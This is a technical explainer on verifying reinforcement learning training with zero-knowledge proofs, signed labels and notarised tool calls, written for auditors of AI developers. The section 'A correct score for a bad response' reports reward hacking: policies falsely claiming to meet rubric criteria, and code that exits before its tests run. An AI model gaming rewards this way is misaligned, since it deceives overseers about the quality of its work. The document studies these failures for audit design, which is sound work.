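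Earlier, Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh of Stanford University built zkPi, which proves in zero knowledge that someone has a valid Lean proof. It appeared at a major security conference in 2024 and won a prize from the US National Security Agency, according to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*. zkPi uses circuits designed by hand for Lean instead of a general processor. Wang and colleagues note that it leaves out some Lean features, including quotient types, which let Lean treat different objects as equal.

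They also wrote a small proof language, µLean. Its proofs took 3.4 to 67 seconds with zero knowledge, far less than with SP1. But µLean can't accept ordinary Lean proofs, and they couldn't produce a zero-knowledge proof for the theorem that the square root of 2 is irrational. For code, *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, describes a virtual machine for checking another kind of formal proof, which can often show that a program is safe. None of these projects was designed for training rewards, but they suggest that a specialised proof checker can take much less time than a general zkVM if the developer can accept a narrower language.

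### Removing the clock and the operating system

The developer can't prove a test run that depends on the state of the machine, so it has to use a fixed rule in place of anything that might vary. This matters most for unit tests.

Test suites usually have a time limit, because some programs never finish. With a 10-second limit, a correct solution that takes 9.8 seconds on an idle machine can fail on a busy one. A proof can't measure time, but a zkVM counts instructions, so the limit can be a number of instructions. A program that never stops is then the most expensive to score, because the developer has to prove every instruction up to the limit. A lower limit saves money but also fails correct solutions that are slow.

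Programs also get the time, random numbers and files from the operating system. Inside a zkVM, the developer supplies these inputs and could choose convenient ones. For example, if a test uses the current time to generate random lists for a sorting function, the developer could search for a time that produces lists a faulty function happens to sort correctly. To prevent this, the clock should always return the same value, the random numbers should come from a committed seed, and the files should be part of a committed disk image. Network access and any other live tools have to be removed.

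Test results can vary between runs even when the tests don't use random numbers. For example, Python normally stores a set of words in an order that changes from run to run, so a program that prints the set may pass a test once and fail it the next time. The developer has to fix the seed for that order too.

All software versions must also stay fixed. An updated symbolic mathematics library might mark two expressions as equal when the old version didn't, which would change the reward. A hash in the training specification should therefore cover the checker, the tests, the language interpreter and every library.

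The developer must also use these rules during training, or it will train on rewards that it can't prove. It can run the compiled checker in a simulator without generating proofs, train on the resulting rewards, and prove the same runs later.

### Showing the responses to the auditor

If the auditor may see the prompts, the responses and the checker, the reward needs no cryptographic proof. The developer opens the commitments to the rollouts and the rewards, and the auditor reruns the checker. For the theorems that Wang and colleagues tested, running Lean took 1.2 to 2.6 milliseconds, while checking a zkVM proof took 58 to 292 milliseconds. Rerunning the checker also means the developer doesn't have to generate a zkVM proof.

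The auditor still needs a deterministic checker, because otherwise an honest developer's rewards might not match the auditor's. The developer still has to prove that it sampled the responses correctly and used the rewards in the update. It may also have good reasons to keep the responses private. A competitor could use them to train its own model, and the prompts may contain customers' data or problems that were expensive to write.

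A reward model is harder to disclose than a rule, because the auditor would need its weights to repeat the calculation. This strengthens the case for starting with rule-based rewards. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting there because a rule has no training run of its own to prove. A rule also has no secret weights to bind and, in most cases, no rounding that could change the result.

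They recommend mathematics and code together, but rewards for code look much harder to prove. Mathematics problems with short, exact answers need almost no extra computation, while proving the result of a test suite could take more computation than proving a reward model's score. A first proof of a reinforcement learning run would be easier if it used only problems with exact answers.

### A correct score for a bad response

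A valid proof shows that the developer applied the declared reward, but the reward may still favour bad responses. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a run in which a language model judged responses against a rubric of weighted criteria. During training, the policy's responses increasingly included claims that they met the criteria, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the rubric required. The judge could give these responses high scores. The scores fell when a model regraded the responses with instructions not to reward such claims alone.

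Ordinary reward models have the same problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the reward model's score can keep rising while the true quality of the responses falls, especially if the reward model learned from few human preferences.

Rule-based checkers have their own flaws. If a test suite counts a program as correct whenever it exits without an error, a response can earn the full reward by exiting before the tests begin. A zkVM would still produce a valid proof of that run. Bugs in the checker can also undermine the proof more directly. Wang and colleagues describe how Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of encryption. The security firm Trail of Bits then found bugs in the program Google had used and produced a valid proof that it had an even better algorithm, which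 it didn't have.

To catch such problems, an auditor has to read the checker and some of the responses. If the developer agrees to open a sample of the committed rollouts, the auditor can regrade them with a stricter judge, as *OPD Before RL* did, and compare the results with the rewards used in training.

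## Which rewards can no proof cover?

A proof can show that a reward follows from certain inputs, but not that those inputs are true. Suppose a program averages three thermometer readings of 19, 20 and 24 degrees. The developer can prove that the average is 21, but not that the thermometers were in the right room.

Many rewards depend on inputs that a cryptographic proof cannot verify, such as a person's judgment of which of two responses is better, or a sensor's report that a robot has lifted a cup. The sensor could sign its reading so that the auditor knows which device reported the lift, but somebody could still have put the cup in the gripper by hand.

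### Signed labels

In RLHF, people called raters compare responses, and each choice they make is a label. A rater can authenticate a label by using a secret key to sign a record that contains the choice, a serial number, and a hash of the prompt and responses. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the secret key could have made it. If an independent registrar lists the raters' public keys, the auditor can tell that a registered key signed the label and that the developer hasn't altered it.

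The raters can stay anonymous if the developer puts their public keys in a Merkle tree and proves in zero knowledge that each signature matches one of them. If three raters judge each pair and the majority decides, the proof can also check that the signatures come from three different keys and add up the votes.

Genuine labels can still mislead if the developer drops some of them. Suppose raters compare a short answer with a long one 1,000 times and prefer the short one 600 times. A developer that wants long answers could discard 250 of those 600 labels. The remaining 750 labels would all have valid signatures, but 400 of them, or 53 per cent, would favour the long answer.

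Numbering prevents this, as it does for rollouts. Each rater numbers their labels and signs the final total, and the developer has to account for every number. The developer should also commit to the list of raters and their assignments before the work starts, or it could leave out a whole rater.

Oh and colleagues aim for privacy and integrity in *Trustless Feedback*, their paper on crowdsourced RLHF. Signatures and proofs of counting can provide both, in the sense that the raters stay anonymous and nobody changes or drops a label, but no cryptographic design can establish that the raters gave their honest opinions.

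### What the rater actually did

A signature shows only that somebody used the key. The rater may have clicked at random or asked a chatbot to choose. A developer who controlled the registrar could register many keys and sign every label itself. Signatures can also make bribery easier, because a rater can show the signed label to whoever paid for it. Some voting systems give voters no receipt for this reason.

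*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who lie to steer the model towards their own preferences. It shows that existing RLHF algorithms don't remove the incentive to lie, and that even one such rater can move the policy arbitrarily far from what would be best for the raters as a group. With k raters, any algorithm that removes the incentive must, in the worst case, perform k times worse than the best policy. Ordinary labelling errors may do far less damage, but valid signatures don't limit the harm.

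The developer can compute, and therefore prove, some measures of label quality. For example, it could show a rater 100 pairs of responses twice, reversing the order within each pair the second time. A rater who picks the same response both times in only 52 of the pairs is little more consistent than someone choosing at random. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) argues for building such diagnostics into preference datasets, partly to distinguish people who disagree from people who have no preference. An auditor could use these diagnostics to spot unreliable labels, but not to rule out bribery, since a bribed rater can be perfectly consistent.

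### From the labels to the policy

Suppose a developer proved the whole training run of a reward model. The relation would contain the usual loss for comparisons,

L = − log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ is the other one. The label only determines which response counts as y⁺.

If the reward model scores the two medical answers 1.2 and 0.7, a label in favour of the first gives a loss of 0.47, and training widens the gap between the scores. A label in favour of the second gives a loss of 0.97, and training narrows the gap. The developer can prove that it computed either update correctly, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on which answer is medically better.

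The developer could then prove every score the reward model gives and every update to the policy, but these proofs would still assume that the labels were good. Offline DPO makes the same assumption about its preference pairs. The effect of a bad label is harder to trace in RLHF because the reward model also scores responses that no rater has seen.

### Search engines and other tools

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or a code host (a website where programmers store and review software). Its rollouts alternate between text that the policy samples and text that a tool returns:

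action = Sample(weights, text so far, seed)

result = Tool(action)

The developer can't prove the second line for a live search engine, which runs on someone else's computers and may return different results later. The search results therefore enter the proof as inputs. A dishonest developer could write its own results praising its product and reward the policy for answers that agree with them. Leaving the search results out of the loss wouldn't help, because they would still influence what the policy writes next.

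A tool can also supply the reward. For example, a coding agent might receive a reward of 1 if the code host reports that a project's maintainers accepted the agent's change.

### Authenticated web transcripts

A developer can't prove that a search result is authentic just by saving a record of the connection. Websites use an encryption protocol called TLS, in which the website and its visitor share the same secret key. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that the visitor, here the developer, can use that key to forge any transcript. To convince an outsider, the developer needs a second party to take part in the session while it happens.

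Protocols that add this party are often called zkTLS. An early one, *DECO* (2019), worked with any website that ran standard TLS, without the website's cooperation. In TLSNotary, an open-source system, the second party is usually a notary. The developer connects to the website, but the developer and the notary each hold only part of the session key, and the notary never sees the readable text. They encrypt and authenticate the messages together through multi-party computation (MPC), a way to compute a result without revealing each party's secrets.

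After the session, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript. The developer can then show the auditor a search result from the transcript, hide its password, and prove that the result matches the commitment.

The auditor still has to trust the notary, because a notary and a developer could together invent a session. The auditor could act as the notary, but would then have to be online for every tool call in the run. TLSNotary also suggests requiring signatures from several independent notaries. Each notary takes part in its own session, so this works better for a stable web page than for a search engine whose results keep changing.

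### The cost of a notarised call

In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), a 1 KB request with a 2 KB response took 14.5 seconds on a cable connection and 3.6 seconds on fibre. On slow connections, most of that time is spent uploading about 30 MB of cryptographic material for each request. For a training step with 1,024 rollouts and five searches per rollout, the developer would have to upload about 154 GB, which would take at least two minutes on a 10-gigabit connection. The developer can run many sessions at once, and proving the training step would probably take far longer than the upload.

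TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster mode that gives up some security. In this mode, the notary forwards the encrypted traffic between the developer and the website, and the same exchange takes 1.0 to 1.6 seconds. The auditor also has to assume that nobody tampered with the network between the notary and the website. Websites may block the notary if it connects from a data centre.

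Longer requests require larger uploads. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an expected upload of 25 MB per session, plus 10 MB for every kilobyte sent and 40 KB for every kilobyte received. A developer who sends a closed model an 8 KB request to judge a response would therefore upload about 105 MB for one score.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) measured how long notarised calls to commercial language models take. With a 500-byte request and a 1 KB response, a notarised call to GPT-4o took 3.3 seconds instead of 2.2. Across the five models tested, the first notarised call in a conversation took 1.16 to 1.77 times as long as a direct one. By the 32nd message, the ratio had risen to between 1.9 and 7.9, because each request contains the whole conversation so far. A judge that sees each response once would avoid that growth. But the public notary in the tests accepted only 4 KB of outgoing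 data per session, which is too little for many long responses.

The software is also unfinished. TLSNotary supports TLS 1.2 but not the newer TLS 1.3. According to its roadmap, PSE, the Ethereum research group that develops TLSNotary, has paused work on TLS 1.3 and plans a production-ready version of the software for the second half of 2026.

### When an authentic page is false

Even with an honest notary, a transcript shows only that a server sent certain data. If a page gives the wrong date for a battle, the transcript records the wrong date.

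The developer may also control the server. The developer could register a domain, fill it with pages that suit its purpose, and have a notary sign every visit. A list of permitted domains in the training specification would prevent that, but many reputable websites publish what their users write. A developer could edit an online encyclopedia, let the agent read the page, and undo the edit afterward. On a code-hosting site, it could own the project that accepts the agent's change.

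Retries are a problem here, as they are with seeds. If a closed judge approves a weak response 30 per cent of the time, a developer who submits it five times has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one approval to show the auditor. *VET Your Agent* acknowledges that its system doesn't stop anyone from withholding outputs or replaying old proofs. As with a proved score, each request would need to contain the step and rollout numbers. The notary would also have to number the sessions so that the auditor could tell if any were missing.

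### Closed models as judges

A transcript of a call to a closed judge shows which company's server returned the score, but not which model produced it. The provider could send some requests to a cheaper model or update the model without changing its name. If the developer is also the provider, the transcript adds almost no assurance, because the developer controls the server. In that case, the developer should instead prove the judge's computation, as it would for any other reward model.

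Intermediaries make the problem worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial services that resell access to well-known models and found that many of the endpoints it tested served a different model from the one advertised. It recommends buying access directly from the official provider where possible. *AEX* (2026) proposes that the API attach evidence linking each request to its response, which would reveal whether an intermediary had rewritten the prompt or cut the answer short. The provider would have to cooperate, and the evidence still wouldn't show which model had answered.

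Statistical tests can help if the judge has public weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual responses that the claimed model would be unlikely to write at any temperature. It was tested on services that replaced 10 per cent of their responses with another model's. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On honest services, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9 per cent of audits. Such a test would be useful for choosing a provider, but it can't authenticate a particular score.

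A provider could go further and prove its own computation. Song designed FlashProve-Next for closed models behind an API, but its random checks can miss a single token. A judge's verdict may be only one token long, so the provider would have to prove that token as well as the rest of the computation.

### Replacing the environment with a program

A developer who replaces the live tool with a fixed program can prove the tool's results too. The simplest such program is a recording. The developer sends a list of queries to a search engine, commits to the answers, and uses only those answers during training. But a policy that learns to search better will send queries that aren't in the recording.

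A local search engine avoids this. The developer commits to a collection of documents, such as a copy of Wikipedia, and to a program that searches it. Suppose the collection has 20 million passages, and the program represents each one as a list of 768 numbers. Comparing a query with all of them takes about 15 billion multiplications, roughly what an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process two tokens. Search engines often use shortcuts that skip most passages, but the full comparison might be simpler to prove.

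Replacing live search with a local copy during training can lower accuracy only slightly. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) trained one agent on a local copy of Wikipedia and another with live Google results, each for one pass over the data. The live-trained agent was 1.88 percentage points more accurate on average across five benchmarks, but local training was 13.1 times faster.

The choice of documents still matters. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) found that the retrieval environment affected search agents' final performance more than the other factors it studied. If the collection lacks the documents needed to answer a question, the model can earn the reward by guessing from memory, and training reinforces guessing instead of searching. *DeepResearcher* (2025) trains on the live web partly because fixed collections go out of date and adapt poorly to new subjects.

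*SearchGym* (2026) builds an artificial world with a verified set of facts and with documents written to match them. The reference answers are correct within that world, so the proof no longer has to assume that a website is accurate. An agent trained there may not cope with the outdated and contradictory pages on the real web.

A language model can also simulate the environment. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), an agent trained with simulated search scored 50.3 per cent on a search benchmark, compared with 45.6 per cent for one trained with a live search engine. The number of pages opened per rollout rose from 2.5 to 4 for the agent trained in simulation and fell from 2.5 to 1.5 for the other. The simulated search snippets deliberately omitted details, so the agent learned to open the pages.

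To prove such a run, the developer would have to prove every token the simulator generated, which could take as much work as proving the policy's own text. The auditor would also have to read the simulator's instructions and decide whether they were a fair imitation of the web.

### How much post-training depends on these inputs

Human judgement remains common in post-training, although published work gives no reliable figure for its share. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that hasn't been peer reviewed, calls human feedback a key mechanism for aligning language models. Liao and colleagues write that many preference-training pipelines rely on reward models. Some newer methods combine human feedback with more explicit criteria. In *RLBFF*, Wang et al. (2026) used one such method to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that matched or beat OpenAI's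 o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on general alignment benchmarks.

*SearchGym* describes reinforcement learning as the standard way to train search agents. Much of the published research already avoids the live web, mainly because of cost. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* used only local documents because repeating its roughly 100 runs with web search would have been too expensive. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) says that training in real search environments can also be slow and impossible to reproduce. Large companies can afford more live training, but they publish less about it.

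A developer could therefore train a mathematics model, and probably many search agents, without live inputs. A general assistant would be much harder to train this way, because people disagree about what makes a response helpful or polite, and that disagreement can't be resolved by running a program.

| Source of the reward | What a proof could show | What a signature or transcript could show | What the auditor must assume |
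|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers or unit tests | The checker gave this reward to this response | Nothing more is necessary | The reference answers and tests are right |
| Reward model trained on human labels | The training and every score, given the labels | Registered keys signed the labels | The raters were competent and honest, and so was the registrar |
| Live search or code host | The reward follows from the text received | A named domain sent the text | The notary was honest, the text was true, and the developer didn't plant it |
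| Closed model as judge | The developer used the score received | The provider's server returned the score | The notary was honest, the provider ran the named model, and the model judged well |
| Physical outcome | The reward follows from the sensor reading | A registered device reported the reading | The device worked and nobody staged the result |
| Fixed documents or a simulator | Every tool result and the reward | The developer committed to the program before training | The program is a fair imitation of the real environment |

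## How are PPO and GRPO updates encoded in finite-field arithmetic?

After the rollouts and rewards, one line of the step relation remains: next state = Update(state, reference policy, prompts, rollouts, rewards). Most of this line is the same as in supervised fine-tuning. PPO and GRPO scale each sampled token's supervised gradient by a multiplier. The developer has to prove how it calculated these multipliers, which takes a few operations that a supervised loss doesn't use. A harder problem is that the resulting changes to the model are often too small to represent in the fixed-point numbers that existing proof systems use.

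### The PPO objective

PPO starts from the importance ratio, which compares a token's current probability with its probability when the developer sampled it:

ρₜ = π(token t | earlier text) / π_old(token t | earlier text)

Here π is the policy being trained and π_old is the version that sampled the rollout. If a token's probability has risen from 0.30 to 0.39, its ratio is 1.3. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of his course on RLHF, gives the loss to minimise as

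L = − averageₜ [ min( ρₜ · Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ ) ]

Aₜ is the token's advantage, and ε is a constant, usually between 0.1 and 0.2. The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε.

PPO estimates the advantages with its value model, the extra network that predicts the eventual reward. If V(t) is the prediction just before token t and rₜ is the reward for that token, then

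δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(t+1) − V(t)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ · Aₜ₊₁

The difference δₜ measures how much better token t turned out than the value model predicted. The constant γ discounts later rewards, and λ, typically 0.95, sets how far credit spreads back to earlier tokens.

For example, a three-token response might earn a reward of 1 at the end, with γ = 1, λ = 0.95 and predictions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Computed backwards from the last token, the advantages are 0.3, 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.485 and 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.485 ≈ 0.561.

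This calculation needs only addition, multiplication and rounding, which existing proof systems handle well. Rounding errors don't build up much. If each step adds an error of at most half a unit in the last digit and λ is 0.95, the total error stays below 10 of those units, however long the response is.

The value model is harder to handle because the developer trains it alongside the policy. A proof of PPO must therefore cover forward and backward passes through a second network, unless the value model shares most of its layers with the policy. The value model's loss is the squared difference between its prediction and a target, which is the advantage plus the old prediction. Lambert's code clips this loss too.

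### The GRPO objective

GRPO has no value model. In a group of G responses, every token in response i has the same advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ, where Rᵢ is the response's reward, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation. The loss is

L = − (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|aᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) + β · KL

|aᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and ρᵢₜ is the ratio for its token t. The last term is the optional KL penalty.

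### One multiplier per token

Leaving aside the averaging and the KL term, the gradient of the loss for a token that clipping doesn't affect is

−ρA · ∇log π(token)

Each token's gradient is its supervised fine-tuning gradient multiplied by ρA, or by 0 if clipping excludes the token. The developer treats the advantage A as a constant when calculating this gradient.

In the earlier weather example, the policy gave "sunny", "cold", "wet" and "odd" probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the sampler picked "cold". The supervised gradient for each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 for the token that was picked. Reinforcement learning scales the whole row:

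| Multiplier | "sunny" | "cold" | "wet" | "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (supervised) | 0.50 | −0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1.73 (good response) | 0.87 | −1.21 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| −0.58 (bad response) | −0.29 | 0.40 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| 0 (excluded) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so "cold" becomes more likely in the second row and less likely in the third. The calculation from the logits back to the first layer is the same in every row. A system that can prove a supervised backward pass can therefore prove this one, once it accepts a multiplier for each token.

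### Normalising a group of rewards

If the rewards in a group are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the first response and 0.0625 for each of the others. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

To prove this with integers, the developer can write everything in thousandths. The rewards become 1,000, 0, 0 and 0, the mean becomes 250, and the average squared distance v becomes 187,500. The developer supplies the square root s as part of the witness and proves that

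s² ≤ v < (s + 1)²

With s = 433, this says that 187,489 ≤ 187,500 < 188,356. No other positive whole number would pass.

For the division, the developer supplies a quotient q and a remainder r and proves that

1,000 · (R − μ) = q · s + r, with r between −s/2 and s/2

For the correct response, 750,000 = 1,732 × 433 + 44, so the advantage is 1.732. For a wrong one, −250,000 = −577 × 433 − 159, so the advantage is −0.577.

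These inequalities take some work to prove because numbers in a finite field wrap around and have no natural order. Modulo 101, for example, 12 − 13 is 100. To prove that one number is at least as large as another, the developer subtracts the second from the first and proves that the result is small, say between 0 and 15. Here 13 − 12 = 1 passes, while 12 − 13 = 100 fails. Real systems use a much larger prime and a wider range. The developer also needs range checks on s and q so that the products s² and q · s can't wrap around.

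The training specification has to state which standard deviation to use. Lambert's formula divides the sum of squares by G, but his code calls a PyTorch function that divides by G − 1 by default. Dividing by G − 1 changes the standard deviation in the example to 0.5 and the advantages to 1.5 and −0.5. Developers can train with either version, but a proof of one would fail for a run that used the other.

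If the reward is always 0 or 1, the proof can skip this arithmetic. A group of four then has only five possible outcomes:

| Correct responses | Advantage of a correct one | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

The developer only has to prove the number of correct responses and look up the advantages in a public table. This is another reason to start with problems that have exact answers.

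### Groups with equal or nearly equal rewards

If all four responses earn the same reward, the standard deviation is 0 and the formula divides 0 by 0. Ordinary software returns an error value, which Lambert lists among the common silent bugs in training code. In a proof, with s = 0, the division constraint becomes 0 = q · 0 + r. Setting r to 0 satisfies it for any q, so a dishonest developer could claim an advantage of 50 for every response in the group. Requiring r to be strictly smaller than s would prevent this, but then an honest developer couldn't prove the group either.

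Lambert's code avoids dividing by zero by adding 0.0001 to the standard deviation, but this fails if the proof system rounds 0.0001 to 0. Akgül and colleagues tested their fine-tuning proofs with as few as 12 fractional bits, where this happens because the smallest step is about 0.00024. It is safer to declare that the advantage is 0 whenever v is 0, or to drop such groups under a declared filter.

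When rewards come from a reward model and are nearly equal, dividing by their standard deviation amplifies the small differences between them. Scores of 2.001, 2.000, 2.000 and 2.000 give the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Adding 0.0001 to the standard deviation reduces these advantages only to 1.41 and −0.47. If the extra 0.001 came from rounding, the rounding error would affect the update almost as strongly as a correct answer would.

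### When clipping switches a token off

Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* explains that PPO's minimum makes clipping work in only one direction, which depends on the sign of the advantage. Suppose ε = 0.2 and training has already made a token 30 per cent more likely, so its ratio is 1.3, above the upper limit of 1.2. In the correct response from the example, where the advantage is 1.73, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 1.73 = 2.25 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. The minimum is 2.08, which stays the same if the ratio changes slightly, so the gradient is zero and this term stops pushing the token's probability higher.

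In a wrong response, the two terms are −0.75 and −0.69. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient passes through with a multiplier of −0.75. Training therefore still lowers the token's probability, which had risen even though the response was wrong.

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Gradient passes | Gradient passes | No gradient |
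| Negative | No gradient | Gradient passes | Gradient passes |

The proof can follow this table without calculating the minimum. For a positive advantage, the developer supplies a hidden bit b, which is 1 if the token is excluded. With the ratio x in thousandths, the constraints are

b · (1 − b) = 0

b · (x − 1,201) + (1 − b) · (1,200 − x) lies between 0 and 65,535

The first constraint forces b to be 0 or 1. If x is 1,300, b = 1 gives 99, which is in range, but b = 0 gives −100, which is not. The multiplier is then (1 − b) · ρ · A. For a negative advantage, a similar pair of constraints tests the lower limit.

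Calculating the ratio requires an exponential. Training software stores the logarithms of probabilities, because very small probabilities lose precision, and calculates the ratio as exp(log π − log π_old). Logarithms help fixed-point proofs for the same reason. With 16 fractional bits, a probability of 0.00001 is below the smallest positive value the format can represent, but its logarithm, −11.51, is easy to store accurately. The clipping test can also use the logarithms directly, since a ratio exceeds 1.2 exactly when the difference exceeds log 1.2, or about 0.182, so only tokens that keep their gradient need the exponential.

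Clipping makes the update sensitive to small errors. In the correct response, raising a token's ratio from 1.199 to 1.201 reduces its multiplier from about 2.08 to 0. An error of 0.01 in a log-probability can move a ratio from 1.195 to 1.207. In DPO, the same error would change the size of the gradient only slightly. The clipping limits matter throughout a run, since Lambert considers it healthy for clipping to affect 5 to 30 per cent of tokens.

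As with the integer reward model, the developer should therefore declare the integer comparison as the training rule and use it during the run. A tolerance around 1.2 would let a dishonest developer choose which tokens within it count. The rule must cover the case where a ratio is exactly at the limit. It must also give the limit's rounded value, because 1.2 has no exact binary form and becomes 78,643 / 65,536 with 16 fractional bits.

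### The KL penalty

PPO and GRPO usually apply the KL penalty in different places. PPO subtracts β · (log π − log π_ref) from each token's reward. The developer calculates these penalties once per batch, before the first update, so the proof can then treat them as constants.

GRPO adds the penalty to the loss, so the penalty has its own gradient. If d is log π − log π_ref, a common estimate of the penalty is exp(−d) + d − 1, and its gradient lowers the token's multiplier by β · (1 − exp(−d)). If a token has probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference policy, exp(−d) is 0.833, and with β at 0.05 the multiplier falls by about 0.008. The proof needs another exponential for each token, including tokens that clipping excludes, because the penalty still applies to them.

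The forward pass through the reference policy takes more computation. Developers can remove the reference policy from the relation by omitting the penalty, as the GRPO runs in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* do, following other recent work.

### The backward pass and the gradient's length

Backpropagation consists mostly of matrix products. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W to get Y, and D is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. The gradient for X is D times the transpose of W, and the gradient for W is the transpose of X times D. Each matrix product in the forward pass therefore leads to two in the backward pass, and the developer can prove all three with sumcheck.

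Multiplying two fixed-point numbers doubles the number of fractional digits, so the developer must round the result. In thousandths, 1.732 × 0.700 becomes 1,732 × 700 = 1,212,400. The developer writes this as 1,212 × 1,000 + 400 and proves that the remainder is in range. *VeriLoRA* uses the same kind of check when it shrinks numbers before looking up activation functions and their derivatives.

Many developers then limit the gradient's length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds the limit, they scale every entry down by the same factor. For example, a gradient with the entries 3 and 4 has a norm of 5, so the limit of 1 that Akgül and colleagues use would change the entries to 0.6 and 0.8.

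Gradient-norm clipping has no jump, unlike PPO's clipping, so a gradient just over the limit shrinks only slightly. But the developer can't prove any layer's update without the norm of the whole gradient, which depends on every layer. One solution is to commit to the gradients first, prove that a single scaling factor was computed correctly from them, and use that factor in a separate proof for each layer.

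### AdamW

AdamW updates each model weight w from its gradient g as follows:

m′ = β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

u′ = β₂ · u + (1 − β₂) · g²

w′ = w − η · ( m̂ / (√û + c) + κ · w )

Here m and u are AdamW's two running averages, and β₁ and β₂ set how quickly they change. Hats mark the new averages after correction for starting at zero. η is the learning rate, κ controls how strongly the weight shrinks towards zero, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

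The developer can prove the square root and the division with the checks used for a group of rewards, but must repeat them for every trained weight. The averages also need a finer scale than the activations. The square of a 0.001 gradient is 0.000001, which is less than a tenth of the smallest step with 16 fractional bits. If the square rounds to 0, the divisor is only c. Akgül and colleagues set c to 10⁻⁸, which would also round to 0, even with the 20 fractional bits that they say larger models may need.

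The training specification has to state the exact update formula, because small differences in it matter. Akgül and colleagues write √û + c in their update rule but √(û + c) in the description of their lookup table. For an û of 10⁻¹², the first is about 10⁻⁶ and the second about 10⁻⁴, so the two versions would give updates that differ by a factor of about 100.

### Updates smaller than the smallest step

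Dividing by √û makes most AdamW updates about as large as the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. Lambert gives 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ as the usual learning rates for PPO, much lower than for supervised fine-tuning. With 16 fractional bits, the smallest step is 2⁻¹⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. An update of 10⁻⁶ is about 7 per cent of that step, so it rounds to 0. A developer could therefore prove a thousand such updates correctly without changing the model's weights.

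Weight updates in real training can be too small to change the weights' 16-bit values. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports GRPO runs on mathematics problems with five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The training software stored the weights in 32-bit floating point and rounded them to BF16, a 16-bit format, for each forward pass. About 99 per cent of the BF16 weights didn't change from one step to the next, although about 99 per cent of the gradient's entries were non-zero. More than 98 per cent stayed the same across eight steps.

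A BF16 weight doesn't change unless the update is at least about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, the sum of 26 updates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the same direction. Fixed point with 16 fractional bits is finer than BF16 for any weight above about 0.002, but an update smaller than half a step, about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, still has no effect. A typical update in these runs was less than half that size.

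Training works anyway because the 32-bit copy, called the master weights, accumulates small changes until they are large enough to change the BF16 weights. A fixed-point proof also needs a high-precision copy. With 32 fractional bits, an update of 10⁻⁶ is about 4,295 times the smallest representable increment, so rounding hardly affects it. The developer commits to these master weights, proves that AdamW updated them correctly, and proves that the weights in the forward pass are a correctly rounded copy. That copy must also match the weights in the proof of sampling.

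Committing only to the rounded copy would leave a loophole. Many master weights round to the same BF16 value, and the range of weights that do can be as wide as dozens of updates. A dishonest developer could move the master weights within these ranges between steps without changing the commitment. A few steps later, the changes would appear in the rounded weights as if training had caused them.

The extra precision seems practical. When Akgül and colleagues went from 14 to 20 fractional bits, their reported proving time rose by about 12 per cent. Their absolute times are doubtful, but the relative increase is plausible because a field with about 2²⁵⁴ elements can easily hold the longer numbers. In a smaller field, such as the 31-bit field in the proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer would have to split master weights into several pieces.

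Their proposal would prove the floating-point arithmetic directly. It represents each number by a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, all stored as integers, so it preserves small updates just as ordinary training does. But floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, which rules out the usual sumcheck for matrix products, so the proof would instead check a random sample of each product's entries.

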